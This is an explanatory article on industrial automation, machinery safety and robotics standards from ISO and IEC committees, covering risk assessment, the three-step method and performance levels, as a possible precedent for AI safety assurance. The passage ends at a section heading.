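# Standards for industrial automation, machinery safety and robotics as a precedent for AI safety assurance

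## What do the three committees do, and what kinds of standard do they write?

Machinery safety standards are technical documents that describe how to design machines that do not injure the people who operate, clean, repair or walk past them. Companies follow them voluntarily, although laws often rely on them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes many of the international ones and works through technical committees (TCs). Three of these committees cover much of what happens on an automated factory floor. TC 184 covers automation systems, TC 199 the safety of machinery, and TC 299 robots. Some of these machines now use machine learning, so the committees' long practice of showing that a machine is safe enough is an obvious place to look for precedents in AI safety assurance.

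### One welding cell, many documents

A car plant might have a robot welding cell, in which a robot arm carries a welding torch inside a steel fence. A worker places metal parts on a fixture through an opening in the fence, and a light curtain (a row of light beams with receivers opposite) monitors the opening. Maintenance technicians enter through a gate. A controller stops the arm when the gate opens or something breaks the beams. Factory computers send the cell its work orders and digital models of the parts.

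No single standard covers all of this. A designer would need at least the following.

| Part of the cell | Standard | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | ISO 10218-1 | TC 299 |
| Arm, torch, fixture and fence as one installation | ISO 10218-2 | TC 299 |
| Fence and gate as physical barriers | ISO 14120 | TC 199 |
| Switch and lock on the gate | ISO 14119 | TC 199 |
| How far the fence must stand from the arm | ISO 13857 | TC 199 |
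| How far the light curtain must stand from the arm | ISO 13855 | TC 199 |
| Emergency stop | ISO 13850 | TC 199 |
| Controls that stop the arm when the gate opens | ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 | TC 199 or IEC TC 44 |
| Light curtain | IEC 61496 series | IEC TC 44 |
| Wiring and other electrical equipment | IEC 60204-1 | IEC TC 44 |
| Digital models of the parts | ISO 10303 | TC 184 |

Closely related parts can fall under different standards. ISO (2015) covers guards but leaves interlocking devices to ISO 14119, so one standard applies to a gate and another to the switch on it. The IEC in the table is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's sister organisation for electrical matters.

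The same cell can illustrate the main terms. Most of the definitions here follow ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second draft of a new edition of ISO 12100, which is the basic standard for all machines. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the swinging arm or the hot torch. *Harm* means physical injury or damage to health, so a ruined car body does not count. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The swinging arm is the same hazard behind a closed fence as it is in the open, but the risk is much lower.

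A *safeguard* is either a guard, which is a physical barrier such as the fence, or a protective device, which is any other safeguard, such as the light curtain. The gate and its switch together form an interlocking guard. The arm cannot run until the gate is closed, and opening the gate while the arm is moving triggers a command to bring the machine to a *safe state*, in which it endangers nobody. In this cell, that means the arm is stopped and the torch is off. A heavy arm takes time to stop, so the designer may add a lock that keeps the gate shut until the danger has passed. Closing and locking the gate does not by itself restart the arm.

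A *safety function* is a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase risk. Stopping the robot arm when the cell's gate opens is a safety function, because if it fails, a technician can walk up to a moving arm. Counting parts is not, even if the same control cabinet houses both functions, because if the counter fails, the plant only loses track of its output. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control systems performing their protective functions correctly. It covers the gate switch, the logic that reads the switch and the contactors that cut power to the motors, but not the steel mesh of the fence.

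Some risk, called *residual risk*, always remains once the measures are in place. The designer has to reduce it to a *tolerable risk*, a level that people accept in the given context and that is at least as low as the law requires. ISO 12100 gives the method for doing this.

### The three committees

TC 184 is the oldest of the three. ISO lists its year of creation as 1983 and its secretariat as AFNOR, the French standards body. A secretariat supplies the manager who coordinates a committee's work. ANSI's *Help Shape the Future of Automation Standards* (2026) describes the chair's role as leading the technical discussion and trying to bring the member countries to consensus. The committee covers automation systems and their integration, from a product's design and sourcing to its disposal. In practice, its work mostly concerns data, such as how to describe a part so that another firm's software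 can read the description, or how to connect a machine's controls to the planning system above them. Other committees cover robots and industrial safety, and TC 184 undertakes to collaborate with them.

Three subcommittees (SCs) do most of TC 184's work, and they differ greatly in output.

- SC 1, on the control of physical devices such as machine tools, has 28 published standards and 12 participating members, according to ISO.
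- SC 4, on industrial data, had 814 published standards, 22 participating members and 12 observers in October 2024, as recorded in ISO's *Introduction & Welcome* (2024). Its best-known families, which ECCMA's *ISO Standards Development* (2025) sets out, include ISO 8000 on data quality, ISO 10303 on product models and ISO 23247 on digital twins, the running software copies of physical equipment.
- SC 5, on interoperability between enterprise systems, has 103 published standards by the count in iTeh's *ISO/TC 184/SC 5*.

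The Auditor's *U.S. Representation Sought for Automation TAG* reports that the parent committee has twenty participating countries. Members of an ISO committee are national standards bodies, and ISO (2025) distinguishes full participating members from observers.

TC 199 writes far less, and most other machinery committees build on what it writes. ISO dates it to 1991, and its secretariat is at DIN, the German standards body. It covers basic concepts and general principles, including terminology, methodology, guards and safety devices. Its scope excludes safety standards for particular products that other committees already handle. Press brakes, for example, which bend sheet metal, belong to ISO's committee on machine tools. In mid-2026 ISO listed 45 published documents under TC 199, one of them an amendment, and eight more in development. Some cover specific subjects such as safety distances,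 two-hand controls and ladders, and nine of the 45 concern the measurement of airborne hazardous substances.

The youngest committee, TC 299, began as SC 2 of TC 184. ISO made it a full committee in 2016, and the *Standardisation Newsletter* of euRobotics, the European robotics association, attributes the change to the spread of robots beyond industrial automation. Service robots, which work in homes, hospitals and public places, fitted badly under a committee for factories. The new status made it easier to set up working groups and formal links with other committees. TC 299 then had six working groups, and ten countries took an active part in drafting. ISO now lists sixteen working groups, 33 participating members and 10 observers, with 34 published standards and 23 in development. The secretariat is at SIS, the Swedish standards body. The committee covers robotics except toys and military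 applications. Its newer groups give an idea of where the industry is heading, with one writing safety rules for legged and other dynamically stable robots and another working on datasets for humanoid robots.

### Type-A, type-B and type-C standards

Machinery standards form a hierarchy with three levels, which ISO sets out in the draft of ISO 12100.

A type-A standard gives concepts and design principles for all machinery, as ISO 12100 does. A type-B standard deals with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Type B1 covers aspects such as safety distances, surface temperature or noise, and type B2 covers safeguards such as interlocks. ISO 14119, which applies to the switch and lock on the welding cell's gate, is a B2 standard. A type-C standard gives detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines. The type-C standard for the welding cell is ISO 10218-2,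 on industrial robot applications and robot cells.

A type-C standard takes precedence where it deviates from ISO 12100 or a type-B standard. ISO's reason is that machinery varies so much. For example, a general rule on distances may fit a particular machine badly, and the people who know that machine may have grounds to set a different one. If ISO 10218-2 and a type-B standard gave different figures for the same feature of the welding cell, the designer would use the figure in ISO 10218-2.

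The designer therefore starts with the most specific kind of standard, type-C, and checks whether its scope fits the *limits of the machine*, meaning the uses, users, spaces, lifetime and conditions for which the machine is meant. The designer then checks that the standard covers every significant hazard of the actual machine and that its measures suit the application. If both are true, the designer applies those measures and need not estimate the risk of each hazard again, since ISO assumes that a team of experts on that kind of machine has already done so. For any remaining hazards, the designer goes back to the full method of ISO 12100, with type-B standards as help. If the robot standard did not cover welding smoke, for example, the manufacturer would have to assess the smoke separately. The manufacturer remains responsible for the risk assessment throughout.

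Once a group of experts has worked through the hazards of a press brake, every later designer of press brakes can reuse their judgement. But novel machines get the least help, because writing a type-C standard requires people who have worked with the machine for some time. For example, ISO 25785-1, the type-C standard for walking robots in factories, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Until it is published, a company that builds such a robot must construct much more of its own argument from general principles.

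### From working draft to published standard

A standard starts as a proposal. In May 2026, for instance, ISO registered one from TC 184's industrial data subcommittee for a framework on visualising product data with AI models (ISO, 2026). Once members accept a proposal, a working group of experts writes a working draft (WD). The technical committee then studies a committee draft (CD). When the committee reaches consensus, the text goes to all ISO's national members as a draft International Standard (DIS), which needs approval from at least 75% of the members that vote (ISO, 2026). A final draft (FDIS) must meet the same threshold in a confirmation vote before ISO publishes the standard.

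In mid-2026 ISO listed TC 299 documents at each of these stages: a working draft on the safety of industrial mobile robots, the committee draft on walking robots, a DIS of the robotics vocabulary and an FDIS on the safety of service robots.

Much of the argument over a standard takes place in comments submitted during ballots. Each national body may propose to change, delete or add text, and the working group goes through the proposals at its meetings. Each country's vote usually comes from a national "mirror" committee. NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes Ireland's, which includes manufacturers of safety equipment, machine builders, users such as Heineken and Johnson & Johnson, and the University of Galway. The committee met four times in 2025, had two experts in the international working groups and voted in 12 of the year's 24 ballots. So a published standard has broad formal consent,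 but rather fewer people have given it close attention.

The process can stall, as it did when the revision of ISO 12100 failed its vote at the second Draft International Standard (DIS). CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that the working group went through a large number of comments in February without settling several fundamental issues. One is the term "tolerable risk", which is common internationally, but the new EU Machinery Regulation uses "residual risk" instead. The group agreed to try again. BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) is the British edition of the third draft, from July 2026, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) invited German comments until 14 September. The 2010 edition stays in force in the meantime.

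Even successful revisions are slow. ISO lets committees choose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months. The robot standards ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 dated from 2011, and in 2016 the working group was about to begin reviewing them. ISO's *Robotics* (2024) lists part 1 as a second final draft in October 2024, with publication expected that December. The official track begins later than a committee's first plans for a revision, but eight years is still a long time in robotics, and especially in machine learning.

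For subjects that are not ready for a full standard, ISO has documents that are quicker to produce and less binding. A *technical specification* (TS) contains requirements, like a standard, but covers a subject where the technology is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible. The best-known example in robotics is ISO/TS 15066, which used medical literature and tests of pain tolerance to set limits on the force and pressure with which a robot may strike a person. It was written when few people had experience of robots working without fences. The committee always intended to move its content into ISO 10218, and has also begun work on a full standard, ISO 15066-1, for the biomechanical data.

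A *technical report* (TR) provides information, such as examples or a survey of a field. It contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. One in TC 184's catalogue, which iTeh's *ISO/TC 184* summarises, works through the example of a digital twin for growing semiconductor ingots. TC 199's report on the implications of machine learning for machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, is also a technical report, as are TC 299's guides to robot grippers and to loading stations such as the one in the welding cell. A standard can later include a report's content. The draft of ISO 12100 includes two older reports as informative annexes, so they remain guidance. An "ISO document on AI safety" could be any of the three kinds, so it is worth checking which one is being cited.

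### Where the IEC and the AI committee come in

IEC standards apply to nearly every part of the welding cell, because nearly every part uses electricity. The IEC's TC 44 handles the electrical side of machinery safety and is older than any of the three ISO committees. IEC's *Strategic Business Plan* (2015) records its first plenary meeting in Madrid in 1959. The IEC's general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, comes from TC 65, the committee for industrial process control, and applies to electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. IEC 62061, from TC 44, adapts that approach to machines. It serves much the same purpose as TC 199's ISO 13849-1, and a manufacturer may use either for the stop that triggers when the gate opens, though the two use different grading scales. ISO admits that readers have found it hard to see how two of its own standards, ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1,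 fit together, and it has added an annex to explain this.

ISO and the IEC share work on AI through their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. One of its subcommittees, SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026), writes the general standards on artificial intelligence. SC 42 is connected to the machinery committees through formal *liaisons*, which give one committee access to another's documents, in one direction or both. It has two-way liaisons with TC 199 and TC 299, while TC 184 is linked only to the parent committee, JTC 1. TC 299 also has two-way liaisons with TC 184 and TC 199. IEC TC 44 and TC 65 have access to the documents of both TC 199 and TC 184, but neither is listed among the liaisons of the robotics committee, TC 299, which instead has a liaison with TC 65's subcommittee on industrial networks.

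The draft of ISO 12100, the basic machinery standard, is better evidence than a list of liaisons of how much one committee learns from another. It adds limitations on the use of AI, such as the type of data used in training, to the limits that a designer must determine where they apply. For more information, it refers the designer to ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's document on functional safety and AI systems, which is a technical report and contains no requirements.

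## How does a designer decide that a machine is safe enough?

ISO 12100 gives designers a procedure for deciding whether a machine is safe enough, but no numerical threshold. The designer determines the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates the risk from each one and evaluates whether that risk needs reducing. If it does, the designer reduces it and repeats the assessment, because a change to the machine can create new hazards.

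Unless another edition is named, the requirements below come from the October 2025 second draft of ISO 12100, not the 2010 edition still in force. The core procedure has changed little. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk assessment software, reports that the diagram of the risk reduction process is unchanged from 2010. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the third draft on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026). The new edition was still unpublished in August 2026, and a catalogue entry from before the ballot lists April 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

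*Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that feeds metal pieces into a computer-controlled lathe and removes the finished parts. Twice in every eight-hour shift, a worker stands in the robot's path for ten minutes to change the lathe's cutting tools while the robot is on standby. If the robot's controller fails, it may send a start command, and the arm may hit the worker at about two metres per second. The protective measures and ratings in the example are illustrative.

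### Limits and hazards

The designer starts with the machine's limits because every later judgement depends on them. *Use limits* cover the machine's operating modes and the people around it, including how much training they have and whether visitors or children could come near. *Space limits* include the machine's range of movement and the room a person needs to work beside it. *Time limits* include the life of parts that wear out. Other limits include temperature, cleanliness and the material to be processed. If the designer of a lathe assumed it would cut steel and the buyer uses it to cut magnesium, whose chips can burn, the assessment does not cover the risk of fire.

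The designer then looks for hazards over the machine's whole life, from transport and installation to scrapping. ISO lists fifteen kinds of task to consider at a minimum. Only a few, such as feeding the machine and removing the product, are ordinary production. The rest include setting, teaching, clearing jams, finding faults and cleaning, during which people tend to be closest to the moving parts. The designer must also consider malfunctions, such as those caused by a software error or a power disturbance, and events unrelated to any task, such as lightning or a burst hose.

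In the lathe cell, the hazard is the movement of the arm. The *hazardous situation* is the worker standing in its path, and the *hazardous event* is the false start that drives the arm into the worker. A designer can intervene at any of these three points.

### Misuse that a designer must expect

The use limits include *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO's examples include a lapse of concentration, a reflex when something goes wrong, taking the easiest way to do a job, and pressure to keep the machine running. The designer therefore has to plan for an operator reaching past the arm to pull out a jammed part, even though this breaks the instructions, because anyone who has worked in a factory could predict it.

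The designer must also consider whether someone could bypass a safeguard and why they would. People have a reason to bypass a safeguard if it slows production, is awkward to use or makes a task impossible. For example, if opening a gate meant a ten-minute restart, someone would probably tape over the gate's switch before long.

The risk assessment does not have to cover illegal misuse or behaviour that nobody could readily predict, although the designer must still consider cyber threats. The exclusion of illegal misuse is awkward because elsewhere in the same draft ISO requires the designer to allow for people bypassing guards, which may be illegal in the country of use.

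### Estimating a risk

Risk (R) has two elements, severity (S) and probability (P). Probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard (E), the occurrence of a hazardous event (O) and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm (A). In symbols, R = f(S, P) and P = g(E, O, A). ISO does not prescribe either function. It refers designers to a technical report, ISO/TR 14121-2, for examples of methods, and companies and safety bodies have produced many of their own.

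Most of these tools use words in place of numbers. A small matrix that appears in Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery*, is typical:

| Severity | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly harmful | Trivial | Tolerable | Moderate |
| Harmful | Tolerable | Moderate | Substantial |
| Extremely harmful | Moderate | Intolerable | Intolerable |

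ISO requires the designer to consider the worst harm that can realistically occur, even if it is not very probable. For the lathe, that is death. Probability is harder to judge. The worker is in the robot's path for 20 minutes of a 480-minute shift, or about 4% of the time. A false start is conceivable because the robot has an ordinary industrial controller, not one built for safety functions. The worker would have little chance of escape, because they have their back to a fast arm and wear hearing protection, although the robot does have a visual and audible warning. A designer might reasonably rate the probability as "unlikely", which makes the risk intolerable.

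The description of the robot also mentions that there are no recorded failures, but ISO advises against lowering the rating for that reason. A designer should not presume low risk from an absence of accidents or a small number of them. ISO uses the word "should", so this is a recommendation and not a requirement.

A simple calculation shows why this is good advice. Suppose 50 such cells have each run for four years without an accident, giving 200 machine-years. If accidents occur independently at a rate of r per machine-year, the probability of seeing none is e^(−200r). This is still about 5% when r is 0.015, so the clean record cannot rule out that rate with 95% confidence. At that rate, a thousand cells running for twenty years would cause about 300 accidents. Accident records are still useful, since even one accident may reveal a hazardous event that the designer had missed.

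### Three steps in a fixed order

Once the designer has decided to reduce a risk, ISO requires the measures to follow a set order, the *three-step method*.

1. *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard or reduces its risk by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices.
2. *Safeguarding and complementary measures* deal with what remains, for instance through a fence, a light curtain or an emergency stop.
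3. *Information for use* tells the user about the residual risk, through instructions, warnings and recommendations on training or protective equipment.

The order is binding because some measures last better than others. Once the designer has removed a hazard, a failed switch or a hurried worker cannot bring it back. Even a good safeguard can break, and people can bypass it. Information is the weakest measure because it works only if the user follows it. A manufacturer therefore may not rely on a warning label where it could practicably have guarded a blade, or on the skill of trained operators where a design change or safeguard was practicable.

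Here is how the lathe cell might fare, using the matrix above.

| Stage | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | Extremely harmful | Unlikely | Intolerable |
| Step 1: workers load cutting tools from outside the arm's reach | Extremely harmful | Unlikely | Intolerable |
| Step 1: lighter, slower arm with wider gaps around it | Harmful | Unlikely | Moderate |
| Step 2: fence with an interlocked gate | Harmful | Highly unlikely | Tolerable |
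| Step 3: instructions and training requirements | Harmful | Highly unlikely | Tolerable |

The first measure moves the loading point for the cutting tools so that workers no longer enter the robot's path twice a shift. This may well be the best measure in the table, but the rating does not change, because people still have to go in to clear jams, the controller can still fail, and a three-level scale is too coarse to reflect the drop in exposure.

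The second measure reduces the severity. The lathe takes several minutes over each part, so the robot can move slowly. Halving the moving mass and cutting the top speed from 2 to 0.5 metres per second reduces the arm's kinetic energy, ½mv², by a factor of 32. Wider gaps prevent the arm from crushing anyone against the lathe. After checking this by testing, the designer might regard a broken bone as the worst realistic injury. The motors and gears must be physically unable to move the arm faster than 0.5 metres per second. If software held the speed down, the speed limit would be a safety function, and the designer would have to show that it was reliable.

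The designer next adds the fence and gate. A controller fault alone can no longer hurt someone who has come through the gate, because the interlock would have to fail as well. The designer calculates separately how reliable the interlock must be and expresses the result as a performance level.

The fence also brings new hazards, which the designer has to assess. Someone could close the gate and restart the robot while a colleague is still inside, or the arm could trap a person against the mesh. The designer might move the fence back and put the restart button outside it, somewhere with a clear view of the whole cell. IBF Solutions notes that the third draft has a new paragraph on machines that a person can enter completely.

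The last row has the same rating as the one before it because instructions do not change the machine, and ISO requires designers to take into account that training and protective equipment are less reliable than proven technical measures. But some risk passes to the user. A technician may need to teach the arm new positions from inside the fence with the power on and the gate's normal protection suspended. That task needs its own risk estimate and probably its own device, such as a switch that lets the arm move only while the technician presses it. The handbook has to describe the remaining risk, the safe procedure and the training required, and the buyer has to provide that training and enforce the procedure. ISO therefore distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the designer's and user's measures together.

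### When is a risk tolerable?

The matrix has a cell marked "tolerable", but ISO does not let the matrix alone decide whether a risk is tolerable. It defines tolerable risk by reference to the law and "the current values of society". A note adds a more practical test, under which a risk is usually tolerable once further feasible measures, or further spending, would no longer reduce it significantly. For example, a second fence around the lathe cell would cost money and protect hardly anyone, so the designer can stop at one.

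The designer must also check that they have considered all operating conditions and interventions and dealt with any hazards that the protective measures introduced. The measures must work together and leave the machine usable, and users must know about the residual risks. The designer may compare the machine with a similar one that meets its type-C standard, but only if the hazards, uses and technical specifications are comparable. For example, even if a band saw for meat looks like one for wood, the designer still has to assess the risks that come from the different materials.

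The definition is new in the drafts, and the French labour ministry objects to it in slides hosted by the software firm IBF Solutions (*ISO 12100 Revision*, 2026). The ministry considers the term too vague and subjective for European law, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks in a set order. It thinks a new diagram in the draft makes this worse, because a manufacturer could take it as permission to accept risks that it could have reduced. CEN-CENELEC reports that European trade unions also want the standard to follow the wording of EU law.

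The lathe cell illustrates the ministry's concern. After the arm becomes lighter and slower, the table gives a probability of "unlikely" and a moderate risk. A more optimistic designer could choose "highly unlikely" instead, in which case the matrix would give "tolerable" and the designer could leave out the fence.

Read as a whole, the text of the draft does not allow a manufacturer to stop at the first rating it finds acceptable. The stated objective is the greatest practicable risk reduction, and a fence around a lathe is plainly practicable. ISO also ranks four factors, with safety first, followed by the machine's function, its usability and, last, cost. But a busy designer may follow the diagram and skip the text, so the French request for a clear link between tolerable and residual risk seems reasonable. France said in April 2026 that it would vote against the next draft unless ISO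 made progress on this and on a separate point about guards for moving transmission parts. IBF Solutions reports that the third draft resolves the point about guards but leaves the diagram unchanged.

### Do different assessors reach the same result?

If one step on a probability scale can determine whether a machine gets a fence, it matters how often assessors differ by a step. In their 2018 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues gave 25 practitioners four written scenarios, including the robot at the lathe. The participants were safety advisers from industry associations, maintenance or safety staff, and engineers specialising in machine safety. Each rated every scenario on eleven scales, six for severity and five for probability.

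Participants agreed well on severity but poorly on probability. On average, 83% chose the most popular severity level, but only 49% chose the most popular probability level. For the robot, all participants chose the same severity level on four of the six scales, while no more than 54% chose the same probability level on any scale.

Part of this difference arises because most of the probability scales had more levels to choose from. But there was still a difference between a severity scale and a probability scale that each had three levels and the same design flaw, a gap between neighbouring levels. Agreement averaged 86% on the severity scale and 52% on the probability scale. Better wording may not be enough to fix this, because agreement averaged 46% on the probability scale in which the researchers had identified no flaws, although that scale had six levels.

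The choice of tool also matters, even when the same people apply it. In the 2012 study, Gauthier and colleagues had two teams of researchers apply 31 tools to 20 hazardous situations and settle any differences by discussion. Sixteen tools rated the robot at the lathe at their highest level of risk, and one rated it at its lowest. Another tool, from a Canadian machinery guide, ranked the robot below an automated vehicle that might bruise someone or cause a simple fracture. That tool had only two levels of severity and put the loss of a fingertip in the same level as death.

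The researchers also converted each tool's results to percentages, and the averages ranged from 37.5% to 91.7%. The conversion itself explains part of this spread, because a tool with only two risk levels could not score below 50%. The reversed rankings do not depend on the conversion, so they are stronger evidence.

Some of the differences come from how a tool combines its factors. One tool used only severity and frequency of exposure, so an interlock on the gate could not improve the rating by making a false start less probable. The tool with the highest average added up scores for exposure, hazardous event and avoidance, so constant exposure counted for as much as the most probable event. This is questionable, because standing near the machine all day should not make the risk high if a hazardous event almost never happens.

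Chinniah, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of the impact of architectural flaws*, tested further problems of this kind, including sudden jumps between risk levels, with 25 experts and six tools. The small matrix above has such a jump in its "unlikely" column, where the rating goes from moderate to intolerable and skips substantial. *Machine Safety*, a summary of the wider project by Quebec's occupational safety research institute (IRSST), explains that a tool can amplify disagreement if it gives one factor too much influence or if its result shifts with the slightest change in a rating. However, the project found no effect from departing from the structure in ISO 12100. This seems to conflict with the 2012 study, which attributed some odd results to tools that left out one of ISO's factors.

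All of these studies belong to one research programme, and 25 people is a small sample. The participants in 2018 also worked individually from short descriptions, whereas a real design team can discuss the machine and ask for more data. But discussion may not lead different teams to the same result. The institute had earlier trained more than 560 people in 16 sessions, and groups that assessed the same tasks on the same machine came to different results.

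Designers often have no alternative to qualitative judgement, because failure data for a new machine are scarce and a precise number based on guesses would be no more reliable than a verbal rating. ISO accepts this and advises designers to spend their resources on reducing risk rather than on estimating it with absolute precision. A simple scale also makes people go through hazardous situations systematically, which is valuable even if their ratings differ.

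I find the order of the three steps a better defence.

A designer who rates harm from the lathe "unlikely" and one who rates it "likely" should both first ask whether anyone needs to enter the robot's path, and both should fit a fence if people still do. Neither experiment measured whether differences in ratings led to less safe machines, and the fixed order of these steps may prevent many of them from doing so. The order gives less protection when a designer uses the rating to decide that no further measure is necessary, or to set how reliable the interlock on the gate has to be.

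## How reliable must a protective function be?

A worker who reaches into a robot cell relies on the gate's interlock to have stopped the arm. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions like this one on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest). The designer derives a *required performance level* from the risk and then shows that the control system reaches it. The current edition, ISO (2023), covers electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls, as long as the safety function has to act more than once a year.

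Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain the method and apply it to 38 example circuits. They work at IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, whose experts were closely involved in developing the standard. They cover the 2015 edition, but the calculation has changed little since. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV, describes the changes.

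### From a risk to a required level

Suppose a worker opens the gate of a robot cell every five minutes to load parts. The designer first specifies a safety function that cuts power to the arm's motors when the gate opens and keeps it off until the gate is closed and someone outside the fence has pressed a reset button. The specification also states how quickly the arm must stop, in which operating modes the function is active, what happens in a power failure and how often people will use the gate.

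The designer then answers three questions about the risk without this function. Would the injury be slight (normally reversible) or serious (normally irreversible, or fatal)? Are people exposed to the hazard seldom and briefly, or frequently or for long periods? Could they avoid the harm? A *risk graph* maps the answers to the required level.

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
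|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom and brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom and brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. It counts as long if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. The 2023 edition gives five factors for judging whether people can avoid the hazard. Any one of three makes avoidance "scarcely possible": the hazard arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or people cannot perceive the danger. An unskilled operator or a complicated machine counts only together with other unfavourable factors.

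The designer must not assume that the controls will help people escape. Hauke and colleagues give the example of rollers that cannot draw in the operator's hand because they turn towards it. After a control fault, they might turn the other way.

The robot's gate needs level e if the arm is fast and heavy, because the injury would be serious, exposure is frequent and nobody could jump clear. If the arm were slow enough for the worker to step aside, level d would be enough. Practitioners in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues agreed poorly on such judgements, so two competent designers could well choose different levels for the same gate. A disagreement about severity has a larger effect, shifting the result by two levels. A type-C standard can avoid the problem by setting the level itself, as the robot standards do for many functions.

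The designer may lower the result by one level if the hazardous event is improbable. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition requires a documented justification for this but no longer explains how to determine the probability.

A low accident rate on similar machines does not automatically justify the reduction. Hauke and colleagues describe a paper-cutting guillotine that could amputate a hand and therefore needs level e. Accidents on comparable guillotines are rare, but those guillotines already have safety functions at level e. Their record shows that level e is adequate, but it is no evidence that level d would be.

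### What the levels mean in numbers

Each level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working, for instance if the switch signals "closed" when the gate is open. If the switch signals "open" when the gate is closed, the failure is not dangerous because it only stops production.

The table converts the ranges into years, assuming continuous operation. It also shows the corresponding safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 62061, the parallel standard for machine controls.

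| Performance level | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The general standard, IEC 61508, includes SIL 4, but IEC 62061 leaves it out because machines do not present risks that high. IEC 62061 also has its own method for finding the required level, which a poster from Pilz, a maker of safety controls, shows as a matrix. The designer adds up scores for frequency of exposure, probability of the hazardous event and possibility of avoidance, then looks up the total against one of four grades of severity. The SIL and performance level scales are close enough that a designer can combine parts rated on either scale in one safety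 function.

### Four ingredients of the achieved level

Designers may estimate PFH by any recognised method. Most use the standard's simplified procedure, which needs four inputs: the category of the architecture, component reliability, monitoring quality and protection against common-cause failures.

The *category* describes how the control system is built and what happens when a part fails. A *channel* is a chain of parts, from sensor through logic to power switch, that can carry out the function by itself.

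| Category | Structure | Effect of a fault | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can disable the function | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | Can disable the function, but is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel with test equipment | Can disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels | A single fault does not disable the function, but several undetected faults may | e |
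| 4 | Usually two channels with thorough monitoring | Neither a single fault nor a build-up of undetected faults disables the function | e |

The limits in the last column apply however good the components are, so a designer cannot reach level e with a single high-quality switch. A component counts as well-tried if it has a long successful record in similar applications, or if its maker has built and verified it using principles that show it is suitable. Complex electronics such as programmable controllers do not qualify.

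The second input is the *mean time to dangerous failure* (MTTFD) of each channel. An MTTFD of 3 to under 10 years is low, 10 to under 30 is medium, and 30 to 100 is high. The standard does not accept a channel below 3 years. Anything above 100 years counts as 100, except in Category 4, where the cap is 2,500. The caps stop designers from using highly reliable components to make up for a weak structure.

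For parts in series, the failure rates add up, so 1/MTTFD for the channel is the sum of 1/MTTFD for its parts. If two channels differ, the designer uses an averaged value:

MTTFD = ⅔ × [M₁ + M₂ − 1/(1/M₁ + 1/M₂)]

Channels of 100 and 20 years, for example, give about 69 years.

*Diagnostic coverage* (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, weighted by how often each occurs. Coverage under 60% counts as none, from 60% to under 90% as low, from 90% to under 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. Categories 2 and 3 need at least low coverage, and Category 4 needs high. Designers rarely measure coverage and usually take a value from a list in the standard. For example, the list gives 99% for checking a relay's position directly through linked contacts.

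Detecting a fault counts toward coverage only if the machine can then reach a safe state in time. If a controller detects that the contacts of the only power switch have welded together but has no other way to stop the arm, its coverage is 0%.

Tests also have to be frequent enough. A Category 2 system must either test itself at least 100 times as often as people need the function, or test itself when the function is needed and still stop the machine in time. For a gate that opens every five minutes, the first option means a test every three seconds. Two-channel systems can be tested less often, because both channels have to fail before anyone is in danger. But if people open a gate only every other year, its switches could stick without anyone noticing. For some kinds of monitoring, the 2023 edition allows 99% coverage only if tests run at least once a month, and gives no credit for tests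 run less than once a year.

The last input concerns *common cause failures*, in which one event disables both channels. Overheating might do this, or a surge in a shared power supply. The standard lists countermeasures and gives points for each:

| Countermeasure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies or designs in the two channels | 20 |
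| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure and similar overloads | 15 |
| Protection against heat, vibration, humidity and similar conditions | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible failures during design | 5 |
| Training of designers | 5 |

Categories 2, 3 and 4 require at least 65 of the 100 points, with no partial credit for a measure. The procedure then assumes that 2% of each channel's dangerous failures also disable the other channel. Two identical channels with their cables in the same duct could still pass, because the other measures total exactly 65 points.

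### One switch on the gate

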